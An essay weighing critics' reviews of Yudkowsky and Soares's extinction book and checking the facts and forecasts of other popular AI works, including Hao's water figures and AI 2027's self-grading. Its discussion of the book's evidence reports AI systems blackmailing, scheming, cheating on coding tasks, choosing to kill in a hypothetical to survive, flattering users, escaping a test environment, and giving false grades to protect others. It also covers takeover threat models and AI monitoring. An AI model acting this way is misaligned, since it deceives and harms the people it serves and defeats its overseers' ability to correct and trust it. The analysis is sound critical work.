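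The book's comparison of AI training with evolution refers to something that happened, but Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection could shape human behaviour only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains an AI system, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine its behaviour. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make corrections.

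These differences considerably weaken the analogy with evolution. But the comparison to an upbringing is also an analogy, and children raised to be honest sometimes lie when they can get away with it. Developers who control every number in a model may still not control what it does in situations its training never covered, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Only tests on real systems can show which comparison is closer.

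Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from real systems in the book's online supplement, which readers reach through codes printed in each chapter. They list six cases:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- An earlier Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks.
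- Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that behaviour such as blackmail, cheating and flattery is what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues answer that all the behaviour listed is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and even Hitler was a person. Collier makes a similar point about "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. She finds it as comprehensible as a jealous ex-girlfriend, and such behaviour has since become very rare.

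Whether the drives are human or alien matters less than both sides suggest. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster. The six cases are good evidence that companies don't always get the behaviour they train for, but poor evidence that a company would nearly always get something lethal, since most conversations with these systems go well.

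Transformer's reviewer also wanted more evidence in the book, but for the opposite reason. The reviewer thinks the authors neglected a growing body of experiments that supports many of their concerns. A reader replied that nobody can address everything in 233 pages and that the supplement covers more, including recent research. Piper checked the supplement whenever a step seemed to be missing and usually found it there, but she doubts many readers will do the same.

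In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the charge that they chose their analogies to suit their case. They acknowledge that some comparisons make the problem look easier, but argue that superintelligence is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus observes that this is another analogy. One could reply that nuclear weapons developed from explosives designed to kill, while AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.

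### Whether intelligence brings goals with it

Changing Lanes' reviewer thinks the book's argument fails at the step where AI systems start to want things. The chapter on this is about 2,500 words long, shorter than his review. He says a chess program defends its queen, and a taxi's navigation system finds a way around a closed road, because each is designed to produce that output from that input. In his view, an AI system that doesn't really want anything has no goals that could conflict with ours.

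Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the comparison, since they think the chess program wants to win. But Stockfish only tries to win the game it is playing, and does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program. A dangerous AI would need goals that last beyond a single task and that it would protect from interference, and the chess example doesn't show that training produces such goals.

Piper finds the same gap through different reasoning. She accepts that humans couldn't contain a superintelligence with long-term plans of its own, any more than her five-year-old could trap her in a room to eat ice cream unattended. But she says most people imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly and has no other aims. In her view, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes that nobody can build such a system in the near term and barely argues for that assumption.

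Chilson thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use a definition to avoid the question of whether an intelligent system must be an agent. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, so anything intelligent enough must also be an agent that shapes the world. But an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that good prediction sometimes requires steering, because a system may have to run experiments. Chilson answers that a weather model able to run experiments would make better forecasts but still couldn't control the weather.

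Chilson is right that the definition proves nothing about real machines, but later events have undermined his own description of them. He wrote that language models have no ability to act in the world, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and plan are conventional software that people can understand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used language models to break out of a test environment, which nobody had designed them to do. Piper's point that companies are deliberately trying to build systems that act on their own answers Chilson better than the supplement does. Customers will pay for AI that pursues goals, even if intelligence doesn't require them.

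### One chance or many

Yudkowsky and Soares say the greatest difficulty in alignment is the gap between "before" an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and "after." Engineers can test and correct the AI before that point, but once it passes that point, any method of keeping it friendly has to work the first time. Engineers have rarely managed anything so complicated without learning from failures.

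Critics who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear most often disagree with them about how quickly AI will improve. If it improves gradually, engineers can learn from a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last. Collier thinks the book's argument depends on a "fast takeoff", in which AI jumps from below human ability to far above it, and complains that the idea gets only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier says it has spent plenty of time there.

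Alexander sees the same problem in the Sable story, which depends on a technique that makes an AI much smarter when it runs on more chips. He doesn't find the technique especially implausible, but it moves the story from gradual progress by many competing AIs to a single system that suddenly becomes dangerous. The authors and more moderate researchers disagree about this very point. He says the authors should have defended such a jump if they think it is likely.

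Barnett and colleagues compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to stay in this middle range for a long time, during which people will see and correct problems. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's models, which became much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company found and fixed faults.

Yudkowsky has replied to Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. The supplement argues by analogy that if people tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew, because the adults would eventually join together and kill their owners. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that an AI that people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near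 Mars because it worked on Earth.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He found Collier's review disappointing and preferred Alexander's criticisms. In a comment on Harms's response, Collier conceded that she had been careless to describe the authors' position in terms of its most extreme version, an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. She still thinks their story makes no sense without a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

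Yudkowsky and Soares are right that slow progress doesn't remove the first real test. If AI systems ever become able to defeat humanity, there will be a first time when they could do so and must choose not to. But slow progress would narrow the gap between that test and earlier ones, because the systems just before it would be nearly as capable and would have shown how they behave with nearly as much power. Engineers test spacecraft on Earth before sending them to Mars. Some fail and many work, depending on how well the tests match the real conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that tests on weaker AI will be a poor match for the first real test, which is only assumed in the dragon story.

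### More certainty than the argument supports

According to Arc magazine, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares at "above 95 percent". These figures are far higher than most researchers' estimates, and most reviewers who agreed with much of the book still thought them unjustified. Mowshowitz would insert "probably" before "dies" in the book's main claim.

Changing Lanes' reviewer explains that such confidence is hard to reach because the conclusion requires five claims to all be true: AI will develop preferences, they will conflict with ours, it will try to eliminate us, it will succeed, and we can't learn to prevent this by trial and error. The table multiplies the probabilities of these claims, assuming for simplicity that each has the same probability given that the earlier ones are true.

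| Probability of each of the five claims | Probability that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

Soares would need to be about 99% sure of each claim on average, and Yudkowsky about 99.9%. Few of their critics would be that sure of any of the claims. Piper was uncertain both before and after reading the book whether anyone could shape an AI's wants so that it doesn't kill us. Transformer's reviewer asked why people haven't exterminated monkeys, which sometimes get in our way. The supplement answers a similar question about horses, and the reader who defended the book added that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species.

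Kraus doubts that a hostile AI would necessarily succeed. Each obstacle that Sable gets past also suggests a defence. Companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could check what they are making, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes. By then there might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to oppose the hostile one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to align those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate against us. That is a fair objection to relying on them, but it assumes that alignment fails for nearly every system, so it isn't independent support for that claim.

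Alexander accepts that a sceptic can lower the estimated risk by multiplying doubts together, but finds it hard to choose numbers that put the chance of the full catastrophe within a decade below 5–10%. Yael pointed out in the Forecasting Research Institute's study that multiplying probabilities can also make survival look unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen would beat an ordinary chess player, even though nobody can predict the moves he would use. They argue that it is just as easy to predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They admit they are unsure about timing. They imagine companies climbing a ladder in the dark, with more money on each rung until the top one explodes and kills everyone. They argue that the only safe course is to stop climbing, because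 nobody knows which rung is the top one.

The chess comparison is a good reason to believe that a superintelligence would win a conflict. Players have tested it in many games, though chess has fixed rules and a real-world conflict doesn't. The comparison gives no reason to believe that a conflict would happen, and most of the critics' doubts are about whether one would.

Readers could think the authors are overconfident and still agree that companies should stop. Piper, explaining Yudkowsky's view, compares the situation to a plane with a 50–50 chance of crashing, which should be grounded first and investigated afterwards. But the probability affects how drastic the remedy should be. Someone who is certain of extinction loses nothing by risking a nuclear war to prevent it. Alexander supports pressing companies to be more open and studying how AI systems acquire goals, which makes sense if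 these measures could substantially lower a 20% risk. Collier therefore objects to treating such differences as details. The proposal to monitor chips worldwide depends on the belief that nothing milder could work, which the book does least to justify.

### Claims that nobody can test

In September 2026, the week after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, CNN asked people in the field how AI would kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University accused researchers of "handwaving" when they appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence. He thinks lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence.

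Xing and Khlaaf gave reasons to doubt particular routes to extinction. Xing said that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, because it all collapses if one piece is out of place. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on materials keep the weapons rare. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Soares replied that he fears an AI that can start from almost nothing and invent something more advanced than nuclear weapons, not one that takes over existing weapons.

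His reply is reasonable if the opponent is assumed to be vastly more intelligent. It also makes the claim very hard to test, because showing that viruses, robots and missiles would fail doesn't rule out a method nobody has thought of. Kraus asks a more useful question about how fast even a brilliant AI could turn ideas into working technology, since experiments take time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would rely on simulations and extract more information from existing data. Chemists and biologists can at least check how far those methods work today.

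Barnett and colleagues make the fullest case against the book on these grounds. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, not for evidence from a superintelligence, which nobody has. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such observations as "noisy", because companies trained these models over and over to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. They accept that this is possible, but argue that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

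Collier calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky expected engineers to design AI by hand and concluded that it would develop dangerous values. Engineers now grow AI instead, and he and Soares present this as a reason to expect dangerous values. If both methods lead to the same conclusion, neither is much evidence for it. Collier thinks they cite current systems when this helps their case and otherwise dismiss them as irrelevant to superintelligence.

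Giving more weight to bad behaviour than to good can be reasonable. Suppose that a model with the right values passes 99% of tests, and one that only imitates those values passes 95%. A single pass is weak evidence, since it is only 1.04 times as likely from the good model, while a single failure is five times as likely from the imitator. So one case of blackmail can count for more than one polite conversation. But many passes together can be strong evidence. The good model is about 62 times as likely as the imitator to pass a hundred independent tests in a row (0.99 ÷ 0.95, raised to the power of 100).

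A conversation about recipes reveals little about whether an AI is hostile, because even a hostile AI would gain nothing by misbehaving. Tests in which a model could gain by cheating or seizing resources are more informative. If Yudkowsky and Soares accepted in advance that good results on many of these tests would lower their estimate of the risk, this part of their theory would be falsifiable. But if they expect a dangerous AI to behave perfectly until it is strong enough to win, safe and dangerous models would pass every test equally often. No observation of weaker systems could then count against the theory, so the objection that it is unfalsifiable succeeds against that version.

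Several readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. One pointed out that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today proves little. A logical argument can be sound without an experiment of its own, but only if its premises are true, and the disputed premises here are about how trained machines behave.

Barnett and colleagues go too far when they call the book closer to theology than science. Khlaaf's standard also applies to their own expectation that companies will keep finding and fixing faults as AI becomes more powerful, since nobody can check that for future systems either. A fear of extinction from AI can also be testable. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study named findings that would greatly lower their estimates of the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares could have strengthened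 their book by doing the same.

### After the events of 2026

Most of these reviews appeared before the end of 2025, many months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The Changing Lanes reviewer republished his review in 2026 with a new preface, in which he partly changed his mind about whether AI systems come to want things. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. The models graded the same transcripts positively about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would.

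He concludes that the models were choosing their answers by the expected consequences, which he describes as "a gesture toward" a goal, though not yet a goal. He still has a low opinion of the prose. The result counts against the view that such systems only match patterns without regard to consequences. But a kind person might also spare someone from punishment, so the result doesn't show that the models' wants are alien or dangerous. It is more worrying for Kraus's idea of using AI models to monitor each other, if they would also give false reports to protect other AI systems.

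A reader of the updated review thought the Hugging Face hack was a clearer case of AI wanting something, namely to pass a test. That reading is fair, and it makes the gap between a chess program and a dangerous agent look smaller than it did in 2025, but the hack isn't evidence that the AI had a lasting aim.

None of the other reviewers named here is known to have changed their verdict. Khlaaf and Xing spoke to CNN two months after the hack and were unpersuaded. The reviewers who already feared AI had no need to change their minds about the danger, and the hack doesn't resolve their complaint that the authors are too certain.

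The public reaction to the hack supports one of Kraus's criticisms. In the Sable story, intelligence agencies blame the AI's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Kraus found it implausible that the world would be so inattentive. In 2026 the companies publicly acknowledged what their systems had done, and senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about it. Yudkowsky and Soares had allowed in their supplement that public alarm might grow, but doubted it would help much because humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

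## Other popular works, and checks of their facts and predictions

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued mostly about its reasoning, because Yudkowsky and Soares give few dates or numbers that could turn out wrong. Other popular works give more of both. Readers can check a fact against its source, and a dated prediction against what happened by that date. A book's main thesis is harder to check, because it usually depends on many facts and predictions and can still be true if several of them are wrong.

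Two recent works have had unusually detailed checks. A reader found a factor-of-1,000 error in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), and the AI 2027 forecasters have graded the predictions in their own scenario.

### Two earlier warnings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when no AI system could hold a convincing conversation. He drew on the history of game-playing programs, surveys of experts (including his own with Vincent Müller) and philosophical argument. He argued that a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that a dangerous machine might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. No experiment supported these claims. Bostrom admitted in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, an admission that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make.

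The Economist's reviewer noted that much of the book was conjecture, but thought the prospect of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking even if it seemed remote. In the New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle rejected the premise, arguing that computers have no beliefs or desires and so can't be motivated to harm anyone. Whether or not OpenAI's agents have desires, they broke into Hugging Face, which makes his objection look less reassuring.

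Bostrom's book, the most prominent one warning about AI, does contain one prediction that can now be checked. He wrote that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, so Bostrom had underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least at Go.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, had more examples to draw on in *Human Compatible* (2019), including AlphaGo and social media algorithms that optimize for clicks even when this harms users. His main claim is that engineers make a mistake when they give machines fixed objectives. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them or switch them off. Mathematical results from simplified models show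 that such a design could work in principle, but not that anyone can build it at scale.

Critics disagreed with Russell mainly about superintelligence. David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, wasn't convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that a machine with general intelligence would also have the common sense not to pursue an absurd goal to a disastrous end. Neither objection has been settled. Russell was fairly cautious about timing and suggested around eighty years, longer than many researchers now expect.

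### Two sceptical books

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using the single name "AI" for very different technologies. They think generative AI is often useful despite its faults, but that programs meant to predict people's futures mostly don't work. Much of their evidence comes from published research, such as a study in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out from thousands of facts about each family. The best team did little better than a simple formula with four variables.

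This part of the book has held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what will happen to a person isn't in the data, and better language models don't change that. Their scepticism about sudden change has a more mixed record. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes weak demand for the web-browsing agents that OpenAI and Perplexity launched in 2025, and poor results from a shopping service that OpenAI tried with Walmart. Walmart did better with a chatbot inside its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. These results fit the view that people take up new tools slowly. But the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, so adoption can also be very fast among programmers.

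The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They call "AI" a marketing term, describe language models as machines that string words together without understanding them, and treat both the promises and the warnings of extinction as hype. Some of their evidence concerns low-paid workers who label data and artists whose work companies use without consent, and improvements in the models since then don't weaken those complaints.

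Their low opinion of what the technology can do has fared worse. Soon after the book came out, a randomised trial by METR seemed to support it, as experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. A later METR study found that AI tools made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These results have little bearing on whether the models understand anything, but they make it hard to maintain that the models can't do demanding work.

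*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders overestimated it a little. The finding favors Todd, who argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, though he says he also underestimated the pace.

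Whether forecasters overestimate AI progress depends on the measure. Participants in a forecasting survey for 2025 expected the best AI to solve 88% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, by the end of the year. The actual figure was 81%. The same people underestimated the revenues of the leading AI companies by about half. The research group Epoch AI argues in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much just because they overestimated benchmark results.

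### A thousand times too much water

One chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao's book about OpenAI, describes a campaign against a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago, Chile. Google had told the government that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times the water used by the town's population of about 88,000.

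The table repeats the calculation from her endnote and from her later correction. The figures per resident follow from the others.

| | As first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, litres a year | 5,329,584,000 | 5,329,584,000 |
| Cerrillos in 2019, litres a year | 5,097,946 | 5,097,946,720 |
| Cerrillos, litres per resident per day | 0.16 | 159 |
| Data centre's use divided by the town's | 1,045 | 1.045 |

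The figure for the data centre was right, since 169 litres a second comes to 5,329,584,000 litres over a 365-day year. The mistake was in the figure for the town. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, noticed that it left each resident less than a glass of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing. He suspected that somebody had read cubic metres as litres, which would make the figure 1,000 times too small.

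He also checked the unit against a local government document, which put the water sold in Cerrillos and its neighbouring districts in 2019 at 54,148,639 cubic metres. Cerrillos accounted for about a tenth of demand there. The disputed figure of 5,097,946 is 9.4% of that total if it is in cubic metres, and less than 0.01% if it is in litres.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, had been disputing claims about AI's water use for months (Undark, 2025). Hao replied to him, investigated with a colleague in Chile and confirmed the error. In a correction of December 17, 2025, Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. She thanked Masley, took full responsibility and accepted that checking whether the number was plausible would have prevented the mistake. In the new sentence, the data centre "could use more water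 than the entire population of Cerrillos".

Masley and Hao still disagree about the word "could". The 169 litres a second is the most that Google would have been allowed to draw, and data centres usually use much less than their permits allow. A Google site in Oregon with the same maximum used about 20% of it. Hao prefers Google's own number because any discount would be a guess, and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it requested 48% more. Both points are reasonable, but in the corrected comparison, the data centre would use more than the town only if it averaged at least 96% of its maximum over the whole year.

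Masley says Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500, but that figure combines the undisputed error in units with his own estimate of how much water the centre would use. To get that estimate, he converts 3.8 million litres a day to 1.77 billion a year, but the correct total is 1.39 billion. The centre would therefore use about 27% as much water as Cerrillos and increase demand on the regional system by 2.6%, rather than Masley's 3%. His arithmetic error doesn't affect his main point.

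Hao corrected a second passage at the same time. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Their figure was for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. They estimated that 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres would evaporate, about 9% of the 4.2 to 6.6 billion withdrawn. The passage now refers to water that AI could "use".

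The first error was missed in editing and went uncorrected for about half a year after publication, and Hao repeated the comparison in an interview. Book reviewers rarely recalculate the figures in endnotes, so favourable reviews are poor evidence that a book's numbers are right. Accounts of the correction can also contain mistakes. The introduction to a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) refers to a best-selling book that "overestimated AI’s water use by one thousand times", but Hao's figure was for a single data centre, and it was correct.

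How much the correction damages the book depends on how one reads its thesis. Masley thinks the chapter loses its point, because it presents the data centre as a continuation of colonial plunder. The chapter does lose its most striking number, but residents could still object to a company taking as much water as their whole town during a drought. Hao's account of how OpenAI is run doesn't depend on the water figures.

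### What AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its coding agents improve through 2025 and 2026, take over programming in early 2027, and then speed up AI research so much that OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, people slow down in time. In the other, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian article based on a Guardian report.

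Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for "predictive accuracy" and included many figures that could turn out wrong. In their forecasts, 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and they didn't claim that 2027 was more likely than not. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 15%, and later years the remaining 20%. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. Readers often missed this, and the team added a note in November 2025 to explain it.

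The scenario's website had almost a million visitors in the first few weeks. Critics disagreed about whether the scenario was a forecast, and Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction.

### A curve that reaches infinity

A computer model of when AI will become a "superhuman coder" underlies the AI 2027 story. A computational physicist examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version starts from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. It sets that length at 15 minutes in early 2025 and extends the trend until the tasks are long enough for AI to count as a superhuman coder.

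The modellers gave about 40% of the weight to a curve in which this length doubles at a steady pace, and another 40% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. An endless series of such doublings takes 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity by then, whatever the starting length.

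Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. The table shows how long AI would take to reach that threshold without the model's other adjustments.

| Length of task at the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

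An AI that started out 60 billion times worse would arrive only eight months later on the accelerating curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on how good AI is today. The physicist found the arguments for that shape weak, and was surprised that the modellers had allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure, one of the most influential numbers in the model.

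The critique shows that the calculations made the scenario seem more precise than they could justify, but not that the forecast is wrong. The physicist accepts that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period. Lifland, who read a draft, agreed with some of the points and changed the model. He had trusted his own judgement over the model, expecting the superhuman coder in 2030 rather than the model's December 2028, and in 2026 he still thought the later date looked better.

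Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, instead argues that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that don't contain the evidence for its predictions. Readers can check this claim now, without waiting to see whether the predictions come true.

### How the 65% was calculated

In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. These are some of the results.

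| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

SWE-bench scores rose by 13 points in the scenario but by 2.5 in reality, so by simple proportion progress was 19% as fast as forecast. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

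The AI Futures Project then combined the scores for the 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The team thought this gave computing power too much weight, so it first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. That gives 58% to 66%, depending on the method, and the team reported "roughly 65%". Its reason for grouping the predictions is sensible, and it chose the less flattering result, but it could have reported 84% from the same scores.

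Individual scores also depended on choices such as which curve to compare progress against. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from the team's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

The scenario began in April 2025, and its rise from full automation of coding to superintelligence spans 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise would come 32 to 51 months after the start, from about December 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project gives the same range, then moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

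### What a self-graded score leaves open

The team deserves credit for publishing its calculations. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, gave a more favorable result than the team's own grading, putting progress only about one month behind the scenario. But when people grade their own forecasts, they decide which predictions count, how to read the vague ones and how to weight the results, and they know how each decision will affect the score.

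The verbal predictions leave the most room for interpretation. One was that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs and make substantial changes on their own. The team judged it "fairly accurate", though few people used the chat programs this way. Another was that no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would occur, apart from ones that users had provoked. The team calls Grok's "MechaHitler" episode a potential counterexample but doesn't settle whether it is one. The team also admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario, so that part was easy to get right.

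The Second Thoughts blog pointed out that the lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the whole argument for a sudden takeoff depends on this prediction. An average can hide such a low score. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the score is misleadingly low. The team had since concluded that the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than it had believed, so it started lower but grew about as fast as expected. Lifland added that the score is an educated guess because nobody can observe the speed-up directly. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that they had misjudged the speed-up at the time as well as its future level.

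The method also assumes that the scenario gets the course of events right and that only the speed is in doubt. A world in which AI masters coding and then stalls could look the same until 2027 as one in which it goes on to superintelligence. A reader of Second Thoughts called the scenario two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and a huge leap afterwards, and said that the first doesn't imply the second. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before the leap, though he worries that people won't notice it. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between his views and those of the sceptics at the company Mechanize is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so they could expect the same scores and still disagree about what comes next.

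### From behind schedule to ahead

The team first moved its forecasts to later dates. tportal, which asked in its headline whether the AI apocalypse was being postponed, reported that the team now expected AI to program entirely on its own in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence around 2034. Observer reported after the February grade that the team's range for human-level AI was 2029 to 2032.

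In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the forecast pace. Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions it counted. It dropped those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which included the large error on SWE-bench. It also dropped those about computing power in late 2025, many of which had been nearly right. The worst remaining error was about public attention to AI. The scenario's section on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, was also mostly wrong, but its estimate that Chinese models would be six months behind was close to the measured gap of about seven months.

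Three months later the team said that reality had overtaken the scenario on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up progress. METR had studied data from inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

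A rough calculation gives the same figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. Using the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so "five months ahead" is far less exact than it sounds. The estimate also covers only one company and one measure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed on some points, and that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

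Lifland and colleagues say the result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. So by their own account the model was badly wrong, this time because it predicted progress that was too slow. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their forecast has moved later and then earlier within a year. Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but movements this large suggest that none of the dates deserves much confidence.

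### What can be checked in a book about extinction

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024, also predicted human-level AI by 2027. A scorecard of its predictions after two years, *Situational Awareness* (2026), marks that one as still open, because models did strong work on coding but hadn't yet shown that they could do research from start to finish on their own. It found revenue well below the essays' figure of about $100 billion a year. The predictions of an intelligence explosion and of superintelligence are marked "pending", so the scorecard has so far tested only the early steps of the argument.

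Any book on extinction has this difficulty, but some let readers check more steps than others. Readers can check the facts in these books just as they can check Hao's. Yudkowsky and Soares report, for example, that Anthropic's model resorted to blackmail in a test. Anyone can look that up, and an error there would be as clear as a wrong unit. Readers can check dated predictions only if the author makes some, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did.

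The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone has no practical direct test. If a superintelligence did kill everyone, nobody would be left to confirm the claim. If people are still alive in 2031, the darker ending of *AI 2027* will have been wrong about its date, but an undated warning will not have been refuted, because its supporters can say that nobody has built a superintelligence yet. A superintelligence that did no harm would refute the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but building one to find out would mean taking the risk the book warns about.

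Readers can only check the steps in between, such as whether AI speeds up its own development or whether models behave differently when they think nobody is watching. Success on these checks is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kokotajlo and colleagues could be right about every month through 2027 and still be wrong about what goals a superintelligence would have, because their forecasts of revenue, benchmarks and coding speed don't test that.

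## Why sources for general readers are judged partisan or speculative

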